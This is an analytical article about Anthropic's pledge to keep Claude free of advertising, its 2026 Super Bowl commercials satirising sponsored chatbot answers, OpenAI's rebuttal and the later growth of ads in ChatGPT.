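# Anthropic's pledge to keep Claude free of advertising and its 2026 Super Bowl campaign

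## What Anthropic promised and what the commercials showed

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, makes the AI assistant Claude. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, an AI assistant with far more users. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would put ads in ChatGPT. On 4 February Anthropic promised to keep advertising out of Claude, and on 8 February it publicized the promise with two commercials during the Super Bowl, the American football final and usually the most-watched television programme of the year in the United States. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the commercials as soon as they appeared online.

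Search engines and social networks have relied on advertising for decades. Whether an assistant can do the same without letting ads influence its advice is a newer question, and the two companies had already given the same written answer to one part of it.

### OpenAI's announcement of 16 January

OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would start testing ads in the United States "in the coming weeks". Logged-in adults would see them on the Free plan and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription that launched in the US that day. The more expensive plans (Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise) would stay ad-free. According to *What do ads on ChatGPT tell us about the AI race?* (2026) in The Irish Times, Altman told a Harvard audience in May 2024 that ads were "a last resort" for the company. But Search Engine Land also quotes him as supposing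 that some ad product might be a net gain for users.

An ad would sit at the bottom of an answer, with a label, when OpenAI had a sponsored product relevant to the conversation. In the company's mock-up a user asks for dinner-party recipes, ChatGPT supplies them, and a grocer's hot sauce appears underneath in a box of its own. The user could dismiss the ad or find out why it was there. OpenAI attached five principles to the plan:

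- Mission alignment: advertising always supports OpenAI's mission, which is that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, and helps make AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives, and are always separate and labelled.
- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them user data.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalization and clear the data behind their ads, and OpenAI will always offer some way to avoid ads, including a paid plan.
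- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and ranks trust and user experience above revenue.

OpenAI also set two narrower limits in addition to its five principles. It would not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be, or near sensitive or regulated subjects such as health, mental health and politics. It introduced the age limit with the words "during our test" and placed the subject limit beside it, so neither is as firm a commitment as the principles. The company also expected the ad format to develop, and suggested that users might soon be able to ask an ad questions before buying.

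### Separate ads and sponsored answers

The hot sauce ad in the mock-up is a separate ad, meaning a labelled advertisement that appears beside or below an answer and does not change it. A sponsored answer is one whose own content favours someone who pays. If the grocer had paid for ChatGPT to include its sauce in the recipe, there would be no separate ad box, and the cook might never learn that the grocer had paid for the ingredient to be there.

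OpenAI planned to choose ads based on what the user was discussing, so an ad could be separate from the answer and still depend heavily on the conversation. Its promise of answer independence means only that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers. This rules out sponsored answers but allows OpenAI to sell separate ads.

Most of the dispute depends on the difference between separate ads and sponsored answers. Someone can consider separate ads harmless and sponsored answers intolerable, or believe that the first will eventually lead to the second. But evidence that one kind of ad exists or does harm is not evidence about the other.

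### The terms of Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic published its promise, *Claude is a space to think*, on 4 February. *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (Axios, 2026) reported it that day, together with the commercial. *Claude is a space to think* states that "Claude will remain ad-free" and that users will not see "sponsored" links next to their conversations, advertisers will not influence Claude's responses, and the responses will not include third-party product placements that the user did not ask for.

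Anthropic's ban on sponsored links rules out separate ads. Its other two commitments rule out sponsored answers, which OpenAI had also ruled out nineteen days earlier. The main difference between the companies' written commitments is therefore whether a labelled ad may appear next to an answer. Anthropic deliberately excluded such ads, arguing that even ads that leave the answer unchanged would spoil Claude as a place to work and give the company a reason to keep people using it for longer. It also granted that more transparent or opt-in advertising might avoid some of these concerns.

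Anthropic's pledge allows commerce when the user, rather than an advertiser, initiates it, in which case the AI is working for the user. Anthropic wrote that it was particularly interested in agentic commerce, in which an AI system finds, books or buys something on a person's behalf, and that it would keep building features for finding, comparing and buying products. The same condition applies to outside tools such as Figma, Asana and Canva, which users can connect to Claude and use inside it.

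That test does not settle every case. Suppose a user asks Claude to book a hotel and the hotel pays Anthropic a commission. The booking passes the test because the user started the transaction, but Anthropic would earn more from some bookings than from others. The ban on advertisers' influence would presumably forbid Claude from favouring the hotels that pay, but the post leaves open whether Anthropic may take such a commission at all. It also contains nothing about ads in products that other companies build on Anthropic's models.

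Without ads, Anthropic has to cover the cost of Claude's free version with other income, and it named two sources, business contracts and paid subscriptions. According to publicity for the commercials, carried by Creative Salon in *Claude Asks The Big Questions In Darkly Comedic Films*, business customers provided more than 80% of revenue, and the annualized run rate (recent revenue scaled up to twelve months) was above $9 billion. A company with that mix gives up less by refusing ads than one with a vast audience that doesn't pay. Anthropic called its decision a choice with tradeoffs and acknowledged that "other AI companies might reasonably reach different conclusions", which was milder in tone than the films it released the same day.

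The post also leaves Anthropic room to change the policy. If it needs to revisit the approach, the company wrote, "we'll be transparent about our reasons for doing so". This commits Anthropic to explaining a change, but it sets no notice period and gives existing users no right to keep an ad-free Claude. The sentence closes a paragraph about widening access, directly after a remark that Anthropic may consider cheaper subscriptions and regional prices. That placement suggests, but does not establish, that the company was thinking of the cost of serving people who pay little or nothing. Manifest Media, in *Anthropic fires a well-aimed shot at ad-funded GenAI chatbots* (2026), reported a stance of keeping Claude "ad-free forever", although Anthropic's post does not use the word "forever".

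### What kind of commitment it is

The pledge is a public statement, and Anthropic cited no contract with users, charter provision or regulator's order behind it. Anyone who wanted to enforce it would have to find the obligation elsewhere, such as in the terms of service. Anthropic's legal form does not create one. The company is a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed in October to sell shares to the public. Its directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns, which they could do with or without advertising. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no plan to sell ads in the filing, but the lack of a plan does not prevent the company from selling them later.

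Laws against deceptive advertising apply to companies' promises to consumers. They would matter most if Anthropic ran ads in Claude while still telling people it had none. An openly announced policy change would probably be hard to challenge under these laws, because Anthropic reserved that possibility in its pledge.

OpenAI's five principles are also public statements, and its announcement doesn't mention outside enforcement either. The wording is firmer in places, with several uses of "always" and "never", and the announcement doesn't mention revisiting the principles. Firm wording makes a later breach easier to recognize, but it doesn't give ChatGPT users anything to enforce.

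### The four films

Anthropic titled its campaign "A Time and a Place". The agency Mother created it, and Jeff Low directed it in Los Angeles with human actors and crews. Claude helped synthesize research, sharpen briefs and manage the production schedule, according to The Stable, while people wrote the scripts.

Each of the four films opens on a single word: "Betrayal", "Violation", "Deception" or "Treachery". In each, a person asks for help from someone playing a chatbot, with a fixed smile and an obliging manner. The advice begins well and turns into a sales pitch.

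Anthropic bought broadcast time for two of the commercials. The 60-second one, for the last half hour before kick-off, shows a man on a couch asking a woman who seems to be a therapist how to communicate better with his mother. In the script given in *Anthropic president talks debut Super Bowl ad, future of AI* (Dunn and McCarthy, 2026), she praises the question and says better communication can bring the two closer. Then, in case the relationship is beyond repair, she recommends Golden Encounters, "the mature dating site that connects sensitive cubs with roaring cougars", and the man looks baffled.

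The film shown during the game ran for 30 seconds. A slight man doing pull-ups at an outdoor gym asks a muscular one whether he can get a six-pack quickly. Gianatasio describes the longer online cut in *Anthropic and Mother Win Super Clio for Best Ad*. In that version, the trainer calls this a clear and achievable goal and offers to tailor a workout plan. He then says that confidence isn't just built in the gym and starts selling Step Boost Max, insoles that add an inch of height. In *Anthropic is going after ChatGPT in a buzzy new ad campaign*, Carroll (2026) interpreted the pull-up as a playful reference to OpenAI's commercial from the year before, "Pull-Up with ChatGPT".

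In the other two films, a student who wants reassurance about an essay hears about jewellery discounts, and a woman with a business idea gets a pitch for a payday loan.

All four films show sponsored answers, in which the same character gives the advice and the pitch in the same voice, with no label or break. Felix Richter, Mother's chief creative officer, used that term when he told The Stable that people ask AI about their health, relationships and business: "Then a sponsored answer." OpenAI had promised not to sell this form of advertising, and nothing in the films resembles the labelled box it had announced. The films also differ from what Anthropic worried about in its own post, which was that a user might be unable to tell whether a recommendation had a commercial motive, since the motive behind the Golden Encounters pitch is obvious.

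None of the films names OpenAI, and the publicity described the chatbot as fictional. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told ABC News that the commercial "really isn't intended to be about any other company other than us". That is hard to reconcile with the campaign's entry for a D&AD design and advertising award, titled *A Time and a Place*, which presents the films as a response to competitors' announcements of ads and refers to "our competitor's motives". OpenAI had announced its ads less than three weeks before the campaign, so viewers who followed the industry had little doubt which competitor that was.

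Anthropic did not disclose what it spent (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The figure of about $8 million reported in the press is the going rate for a slot in the game. An executive at NBCUniversal, the broadcaster, told Fortune (2026) that 30 seconds sold for $8 million on average and that a handful of slots sold for more than $10 million. Anthropic's total would also include the pregame minute and production costs, neither of which is public. Fortune also reported that NBC had sold out its ad space in September, so Anthropic probably held its slot well before OpenAI announced anything, unless it took over another advertiser's.

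### The line that changed, and the start of ChatGPT's ads

The films that Anthropic released on 4 February closed with the words "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The commercial that aired during the game on 8 February ended differently. *Anthropic's Super Bowl ad has a change* (2026), an item from The Verge's coverage that survives on a mirror site, reports the new wording as "There is a time and place for ads", followed by "Your conversations with AI should not be one of them." Creative Salon prints almost the same words as the punchline of the in-game film, which supports the report. Neither account covers the closing line of the pregame film as broadcast.

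Many reporters missed that the line had changed. The morning after the game, Goldman (2026) wrote in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* that all the spots carried the original line, which was true of the online versions.

The change matters for judging the campaign because the two lines make different claims. The original combines a statement about the industry, accurate as far as OpenAI's plans went, with a promise about Claude. Placed under a scene of a sponsored answer, it implies that such answers are coming. The replacement is an opinion about where ads belong, with no prediction about a rival and no pledge about Claude. Neither account gives Anthropic's reason for the change. It may have been a concession to Altman, who had called the films dishonest in the days between the two versions. But the new words also echo the campaign's title and the opening of the 4 February post,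 so Mother may have had them ready before he objected.

OpenAI had not begun testing ads in ChatGPT when the commercials aired. Ars Technica, in *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026), put the start of testing some weeks before the commercials, but OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) dated it to 9 February, the day after the game. As planned in January, logged-in US adults on Free and Go saw labelled ads separate from the answers. OpenAI now said that it would match ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier interactions with ads, and that advertisers would receive only aggregate figures such as views and clicks. Free users could also opt out of ads without paying, but would then get fewer free messages a day.

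## The arguments about honesty, incentives, access and control

Altman replied to the commercials on 4 February in a post on X, which Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) reproduces in full. He said the commercials were funny and that he had laughed, but asked why Anthropic "would go for something so clearly dishonest". He then made two charges that he ranked as more important. He wrote that Anthropic sells "an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI wants to reach billions who can't pay, and that Anthropic "wants to control what people do with AI". Much of the rest of the post promoted Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

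Kate Rouch, OpenAI's chief marketing officer, posted the same day. "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control," she wrote, according to Ars Technica, adding that Anthropic wanted powerful AI "tightly controlled in small rooms in San Francisco and Davos". In Marketing Brew's *OpenAI's CMO on the brand's Super Bowl spot, the AI Bowl* (2026), she attributed her post to "a moment of passion", but still called the films untrue and said that access to AI shouldn't depend on ability to pay.

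### Whether the films were dishonest

OpenAI had already promised answer independence when Anthropic released four films about sponsored answers, and Altman's case relies mostly on that earlier promise. He repeated the argument on the talk show TBPN on 5 February, saying that if ChatGPT worked as the films suggested, people "would rightfully stop using the product", as PPC Land reported.

One defence is that the films are satire and so exaggerate. Few viewers would expect an assistant to recommend Golden Encounters to a man who has asked about his mother. But Anthropic also changed the kind of ad OpenAI had planned. A satire of the announced format would have shown the therapist finishing her advice, then a labelled card for the dating site beneath her.

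The films name no company, but their depiction of the products on sale was wrong even if Anthropic had the whole industry in mind. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared the official documentation of the main AI products as of May 2026 and found that the major advertising systems all kept ads visibly apart from the generated answer. Microsoft's Copilot perhaps came closest to the films, since it introduces its ads with an "ad voice" that explains their connection to the conversation, but those ads also appear below the answer.

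The films are easier to defend as a warning about where ads lead. The Decoder's *Altman claims ChatGPT has more users in Texas alone than Claude* makes this argument, noting that OpenAI was planning to go public and would face pressure to increase revenue. Altman had voiced the same worry in 2024, when he called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", a remark quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026). PPC Land also recounts a December 2025 report in The Information that OpenAI employees had considered giving sponsored information preferential treatment in ChatGPT's responses. If the report is right, employees were discussing sponsored answers weeks before the company ruled them out, and Altman's claim that it would "obviously never" run such ads makes the decision sound easier than it was. The report doesn't show that OpenAI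 meant to break the principle after adopting it.

The films were misleading because they would have given a viewer who knew nothing of OpenAI's plans a false idea of them. Whether they were dishonest depends on what Anthropic knew. In its own blog post, Anthropic treated separate ads and sponsored answers as different cases, wrote that "not all advertising implementations are equivalent" and allowed that other companies might reasonably choose differently. It therefore understood the distinction but left it out of the films. A prediction that labelled ads will turn into sponsored answers would have been fair comment, but the original closing line, "Ads are coming to AI", reads as an announcement. Altman was mostly right on this point, though "clearly dishonest" is stronger than the evidence of intent supports.

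### What ads would reward

Anthropic's written argument is more careful than its films, and Altman's post did not address it. The argument starts with a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore possible causes, such as stress, habits or the bedroom itself. An assistant that earns money from ads would also consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. The two aims will often agree, since some people who sleep badly do need a new mattress. When they disagree, the user may have no way of knowing. People can compare sponsored search results with the others, but they never see the answer a chatbot would have given without a sponsor. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights similarly argues that ChatGPT users can't check whether OpenAI has tilted an answer towards a product, because they have no access to the chatbot's training.

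The argument so far concerns sponsored answers, which OpenAI's principle of answer independence addresses if OpenAI keeps to it. PPC Land reported that separate AI systems would judge whether a conversation showed commercial intent, which would let OpenAI choose ads without involving the model that writes the answer. The sleep example should not produce an ad in ChatGPT, because OpenAI excluded health topics from its test. But this depends on software recognizing the topic, and a question about sleep can be a medical complaint or a request for blackout curtains. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that a language model can sort such questions reliably across billions of conversations.

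Anthropic also urged caution because developers don't fully understand how the goals they set for a model turn into particular behaviour. A company that trained a model partly to earn ad revenue might get results it never intended. This argument is stronger against using ad revenue as a training goal than against displaying ads in labelled boxes.

Anthropic's main argument against ads kept separate from a chatbot's answers was that they still create an incentive to increase engagement. A company that sells views has a reason to increase how long people use its product and how often they return, even if advertisers don't influence the answers. Yet the most useful conversation may be a short one that resolves the user's question. OpenAI's January promise not to optimize for time spent doesn't cover how often people return, which also concerned Anthropic. Nor does it remove the incentive, because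 OpenAI would still earn more if people spent more time in the product. How much more depends partly on how it sells the ads. Qiu and Mei report that advertisers can pay per thousand views or per click. Compared with payment per view, payment per click rewards conversations that end in a purchase more than it rewards long ones.

Anthropic's last argument is historical. It wrote that advertising incentives tend to expand as companies build them into revenue targets and product plans, though the post gives no examples. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights expects the pressure to come from advertisers, who will want more than a labelled box in a product whose appeal is personal conversation. The risk of users leaving, which Altman raised, is a real check on that pressure, but only for abuses that people notice. Users would probably abandon an assistant that interrupted family advice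 with an ad for a dating site, but they would be much slower to react if it moved a sponsor's mattress from third to first in a list of recommendations.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised the same doubt about Anthropic. He cited the sentence in which Anthropic reserved the right to revisit its approach, and asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on X to commit to never selling users' attention or data to advertisers. The question was fair because, if revenue targets weaken promises at ad-funded companies, they could also weaken a promise not to become one.

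Another objection to the contrast is that ads are not the only source of income that rewards heavy use. Anthropic overstated its case when it wrote, of requests such as researching running shoes, that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer." A flat subscription brings in the same amount however long the customer spends with Claude, and long sessions use more of the company's computing power. But Anthropic still needs subscribers to return often enough to renew, and it gains when free users want more than their allowance.

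Usage fees create a more direct incentive, because developers pay for Claude by the token, a small unit of text that the model reads or writes. A coding agent that takes unnecessary steps therefore costs the customer more and earns Anthropic more. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to about $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and attributes the rise partly to the tokens that coding agents consume. OpenAI also charges developers by the token.

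Advertising adds an outside party with an interest in what the user buys. Neither a subscription nor a usage fee gives Anthropic a reason to prefer one brand of running shoe over another, and customers who pay by use can at least see the bill. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest against sponsored answers, which both companies have ruled out. The companies differ over ads kept separate from answers. The case against those ads relies on an incentive to increase engagement, which other business models partly share, and on a prediction that the separation won't last.

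### Who pays for free access

Altman's phrase about rich people leaves out the free version of Claude. *OpenAI CEO mocked for 'tantrum' over rival's Super Bowl ad* (Winston, 2026) points out that both companies offer a free version and charge for more capable ones. Their main paid plans also cost the same. ChatGPT Plus was $20 a month and Pro was $200 (Fortune, 2026), and Claude Pro was also $20. OpenAI's cheaper Go plan was due to carry ads, so the cheapest paid plan without ads cost the same at both companies.

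Altman and Rouch made different claims about scale. Altman wrote, "More Texans use ChatGPT for free than total people use Claude in the US." Rouch went further, saying that ChatGPT has more free users in Texas than Claude has users worldwide. Texas has roughly 31 million people, so her claim could be true only if Claude had fewer users than that globally. Altman gave no counts in his post. When Marketing Brew asked Rouch about the line, she said it was meant to help people picture the difference between the business models, and she gave no figures either. One or both claims may well be true, but they compare popularity and don't show that Claude is expensive or that ChatGPT's free users would lose access without ads.

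The cost of serving those users is a better argument. Ars Technica reported in February that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and that about 5% of them paid, so some 760 million brought in no subscription revenue. By 2 November it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Sacra. Investors can cover the cost of free users for a time, and ChatGPT's free version ran without ads for more than three years. But internal documents described by The Information projected that OpenAI would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026.

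OpenAI's formal case for ads is more modest than Altman's. When it began testing them, OpenAI wrote that ads help fund the infrastructure behind its Free and Go plans and support better free and low-cost options. By this account, ads affect how good the free service is and how much people can use it, not whether it exists. OpenAI's opt-out for free users suggests the same, since it gives them a limited service without ads, similar to Claude's free plan.

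Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, objected that refusing ads is easy for a company without a mass consumer audience. Anthropic's reliance on business customers supports his objection, which suggests that the pledge would be harder to keep if Claude became as popular as ChatGPT. But his objection doesn't weaken the argument about incentives, because a company can be right about ads even if it has little to lose by refusing them.

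An economic model from October 2026 allows a closer look at whether ads widen access. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, assume a single AI platform with no competitors. It offers a menu of plans, each with a quality q, an ad load α between 0 and 1, and a price T. People differ in how much they value quality. The authors call this value θ, spread it evenly between 0 and 1, and assume that the platform can't observe it. A person's benefit from a plan is

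θq(1 − δα) − T

where δ is the share of quality that a full load of ads destroys. Ads can do this by distorting the advice, or simply by making people trust the assistant less and tell it less. Better quality costs the platform more to supply. It also makes ads more valuable, at a rate the authors call λ.

Without ads, this platform provides nothing useful to the half of the population that values quality least. Selling them a cheap plan would lead some customers on more expensive plans to switch down, and the platform would lose more than it gained. Ads can change this because the platform then earns something from serving these people well. The point on the θ scale at which useful service begins falls from 1/2 to 1/2 − λ/(2(1 − δ)).

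The paper gives an example with δ at 0.6 and λ at 0.2. The starting point falls to 1/4, so a quarter of the population gets useful service that it would not have had under subscriptions alone. The bottom quarter still gets nothing useful. Everyone between the 25th and roughly the 67th percentile is better off than without ads, and everyone above that is worse off, including roughly the top 15%, who see no ads. Their service stays the same, but the platform can charge them more for it because the plans below theirs have become less attractive.

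This supports Altman's central point that ads can pay for useful service to people whom subscriptions would leave out. It also suggests that ads can affect customers on ad-free plans, and it does not justify unlimited advertising. In another example in the paper, where a full load of ads destroys 90% of quality, consumers as a group are about 24% worse off with unrestricted ads than with none. A cap at 78% of the full load leaves them about 18% better off than a ban would. But where some people still have no useful service, lowering the cap slightly from the maximum makes consumers worse off overall, because it cuts the revenue that pays for quality.

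How far these results apply to the two companies is less certain. The result on access depends on λ. If better service did not make ads more valuable, the lower half would again get nothing useful. Ji and colleagues treat that link as an assumption, and say that the industry practices they cite don't prove it. Their ad-free platform relies on subscriptions from its users, whereas Anthropic can also use business revenue to support a free version. Real ChatGPT subscribers who dislike the price can also switch to Claude, which presumably limits how much OpenAI could raise it. The model therefore shows that ads can widen access under plausible conditions, but not that free access for billions requires them.

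### The charge of control

Altman supported his claim that Anthropic is "authoritarian" with three accusations. The first was that Anthropic blocks companies it dislikes, including OpenAI, from using its coding product. He gave no date, reason or terms for the block. If this happened as he described, Anthropic refused to supply a direct competitor, which may be petty or anticompetitive. It would not restrict what the public can do with AI, since OpenAI has its own coding agent, and Altman said in the same post that people had downloaded its new app 500,000 times since Monday.

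His second accusation, that Anthropic wants to write the rules for what people can and can't use AI for, is true of Anthropic's own products, for which it publishes and updates a usage policy. OpenAI also has usage policies, and it decides which businesses may advertise in ChatGPT and which topics ads must avoid. If writing such rules makes a company authoritarian, then both companies are, and OpenAI's rules apply to far more people.

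Altman's third charge was that Anthropic now wants "to tell other companies what their business models can be". Anthropic criticized a business model by mocking it on television, but it has no power to stop OpenAI from selling ads. In its blog post, Anthropic had expressly accepted that other companies might choose to sell them. PC Gamer called this part of Altman's post absurd, and its judgment is hard to dispute on the business-model charge.

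Rouch's line about small rooms in San Francisco and Davos appeals to a serious concern about a few companies setting the terms on which everyone else uses a powerful technology. But OpenAI is also a San Francisco company that sets its own terms. Altman wrote that OpenAI is committed to "broad, democratic decision making", without naming any decision that people outside the company would get to make. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave users a vote on whether its chatbot should carry ads.

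## What both companies have done since February 2026

ChatGPT carried no ads when Anthropic's commercials aired, so much of the argument about the commercials relied on predictions. Ten months later, OpenAI sells ads in 89 countries, and Anthropic, which has no advertising business, has filed to sell shares to the public.

### The growth of ChatGPT's ads

On 26 March, about six weeks into the US test, OpenAI announced that Canada, Australia and New Zealand would come next. In May it added the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and by 11 August ads had launched in all five. A week later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced 31 more countries. The total was 63 on 24 September, according to Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (2026). On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* announced an expansion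 that brought the total to 89. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 for the same day, but adding the 26 new countries to its own September total of 63 gives 89.

Buying an ad also became easier. Advertisers at first had to go through OpenAI's sales staff, an agency or a partner company, but in May OpenAI opened a self-service tool, Ads Manager, to US advertisers of all sizes outside restricted categories. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported that US advertisers could by then reach people using ChatGPT without logging in, whereas the February test had covered only logged-in adults. The Information counted 20,000 advertisers in late August and more than 100,000 in October. The October figure includes everyone who has run a campaign since launch, so fewer are probably active at any one time.

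OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that its annualized run rate for ads had reached $1 billion by 31 August. In early December its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that the rate had been $2 billion before the holidays and had risen to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day that fell on 30 November. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the $3 billion figure may reflect a seasonal peak. Retailers spend heavily on ads that week, so projecting a peak over twelve months exaggerates the size of the business. Actual ad revenue for 2026 will be well below $2 billion, since the business started from nothing in February and didn't reach a $1 billion annual rate until late summer.

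### How OpenAI chooses an ad

*CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) uses OpenAI's help pages to describe how advertisers place ads. An advertiser sets a budget and a bid, then writes the ad card that users see, with a title of up to 50 characters and a description of up to 100. The advertiser also writes "context hints", which users don't see, explaining in ordinary sentences what it offers, who might want it and when.

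OpenAI's system ranks the available ads by comparing their cards and hints with what the user is discussing. OpenAI gave more detail in October. According to the summary in Osmundson (2026), *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a custom language model infers what the user wants over several turns, and the system then runs an auction and places the winning ad.

Zhang and colleagues call it a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In such an auction, the platform usually multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose a meal-kit company bids $2 a click with a relevance score of 0.9, and a sportswear shop bids $3 with a score of 0.5. The meal-kit company wins by 1.8 to 1.5 and pays about $1.67, the lowest bid that would have matched the shop's 1.5. If the shop had bid $4, it would have won with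 the less relevant ad. OpenAI may weigh bids and relevance differently, but bids clearly affect which ad wins. In February, OpenAI had written only that it would show the most relevant ad first when several advertisers fitted the conversation. That may have been a simplification, or OpenAI may have changed the rule as more advertisers arrived.

The link between a question and an ad can be indirect. When someone asked ChatGPT "How can I build muscle?", one of the ads was for HelloFresh, which delivers meal kits. The user hadn't mentioned food, but ChatGPT's answer discussed protein, and HelloFresh was advertising high-protein meals. If the system matched the ad to the answer, it would still comply with answer independence, which only forbids ads from influencing answers.

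Advertisers can improve their chances by writing better hints. Zhang and colleagues ranked sets of competing ads with and without hints for one ad, repeating the comparison more than 1.19 million times. On average, hints moved the ad up 0.56 to 1.16 places, depending on the set of ads, and raised its chance of coming first by 5 to 14 percentage points. The researchers used their own ranking models rather than OpenAI's. They also gave hints to only one advertiser at a time, so the advantage would presumably shrink once every advertiser wrote them. They did not check whether the ad suited the user any better.

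SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by a company that sells search-marketing software, found that about one ad in seven had nothing to do with the prompt. In one case, described by Search Engine Land, a question about newspaper subscriptions produced an ad for an electricity supplier. Such an ad may still match something else OpenAI knows about the user, or OpenAI may have had no better ad to show.

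OpenAI already used past chats to choose ads in February. In August, it said more broadly that the system may draw on the user's "broader ChatGPT experience", depending on the country and the user's settings. By 18 August, advertisers could also target ads by location and use "custom audiences", which on other platforms are usually lists of people the advertiser already knows, such as past customers. OpenAI had also introduced a pixel, a piece of code that an advertiser adds to its own website so that OpenAI can connect an ad with what a visitor does there. Advertisers can now set the system to aim for purchases instead of views or clicks.

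### Who sees the ads

The most detailed outside evidence comes from *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (August 2026), by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa. It is a sock-puppet audit, which uses simulated accounts to observe how a platform treats different kinds of user. According to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers set up 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

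That is fewer than three ads for every hundred conversations. SE Ranking saw ads on about 26% of its prompts, but it had chosen commercial prompts, where companies have the most reason to advertise.

Lurie and colleagues found that accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. For every additional $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an ad were multiplied by 0.98. (The odds are the chance of seeing an ad divided by the chance of not seeing one.) Two per cent sounds negligible, but it compounds. Between two accounts whose neighbourhoods differ by $50,000, the ratio is

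0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

so the richer account has about 0.36 times the odds of the poorer one. If the poorer account had a 5% chance of seeing an ad in a given conversation, the richer one would have a chance of about 1.9%. This is a rough figure, because rounding matters over fifty steps. A true ratio anywhere from 0.975 to 0.985 would round to 0.98, and the result would then lie between 0.28 and 0.47. The calculation also assumes that each extra $1,000 has the same proportional effect at every level of income.

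The audit's design can't establish what caused the pattern. OpenAI may value some audiences differently, advertisers may target particular places, or the simulated accounts may have held different conversations. Location targeting could produce an income gap even if no one targeted customers by income, though it is unclear whether advertisers used it during the audit. The researchers also relied on test accounts, whose chat histories are shorter and tidier than those of real people. They found no significant relationship between race and ads, but warned that their sample was too small to rule one out.

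If the same income gap exists among real users, it complicates OpenAI's argument about access. Wealthier people can already avoid ads by subscribing, and the gap would mean that poorer users also see more ads than wealthier users on the same ad-supported plans. Poorer users might still be better off, depending on how much the ads improve the free service, which the audit didn't measure.

### Whether OpenAI has kept its principles

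Answer independence matters most, and no evidence has emerged that OpenAI has violated it. Lurie and colleagues found that ads were clearly separated from ChatGPT's text, and every ad in SE Ranking's study appeared below the answer. These findings only concern layout, and an advertiser could in theory influence the wording of an answer even if its ad appeared separately.

SE Ranking comes slightly closer to testing for influence. In 96.37% of placements, the advertiser wasn't among the sources that ChatGPT cited in its answer, so buying an ad evidently doesn't routinely lead to a citation. But ChatGPT could favour a brand without citing its website. A better test would track how often ChatGPT recommends a brand before and after it starts advertising, and compare the change with that for similar brands that never advertise.

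In March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low ad dismissal rates. In August it wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong". The later claim is weaker, because a score can fall and still be strong. OpenAI published no figures with either statement and didn't explain what it measures or whether it compares people who see ads with people who don't. A low dismissal rate could mean that users like the ads or that they ignore them. Even detailed figures wouldn't show whether ads had influenced users without their noticing.

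OpenAI seems to have moved furthest from its February description on sensitive subjects such as health and politics, which it had excluded from the test. SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode, and also found them in its news and politics category. OpenAI had said it would expand as its safeguards matured, so it may have relaxed the rule. Its software may also be misclassifying borderline questions, such as those about health insurance, a risk the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights had raised.

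The new tools let OpenAI learn more from advertisers. A pixel, for example, lets it connect someone's use of ChatGPT with a purchase on another company's website. OpenAI maintains that advertisers still cannot read conversations, which is compatible with its privacy promise, since that promise covers only what advertisers receive. In February OpenAI also promised guardrails against narrow targeting. Whether custom audiences are consistent with that promise will depend on how small a group an advertiser may select.

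OpenAI has kept the main part of its promise of choice, since Plus, Pro and Enterprise remain free of ads. Showing ads to people who aren't logged in is harder to reconcile with its age limit, because OpenAI has much less information for judging the age of someone without an account.

OpenAI's remaining promise about the product was not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. It has published nothing that would let an outsider check this, but the way it sells ads is some indirect evidence. By August, advertisers in most campaigns paid by the click or asked OpenAI to optimize for an outcome such as a sale. That weakens the engagement incentive that worried Anthropic, but gives OpenAI a more direct interest in whether the user buys something.

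### Anthropic's prediction that ads would expand

ChatGPT's ads have spread, as Anthropic's argument about incentives implied they would. But OpenAI had said in February that it intended to add formats and ways of buying ads, so growth was easy to predict. Wider reach is also not evidence that anyone altered an answer, since the ads shown below answers in Peru are the same kind as those in the United States.

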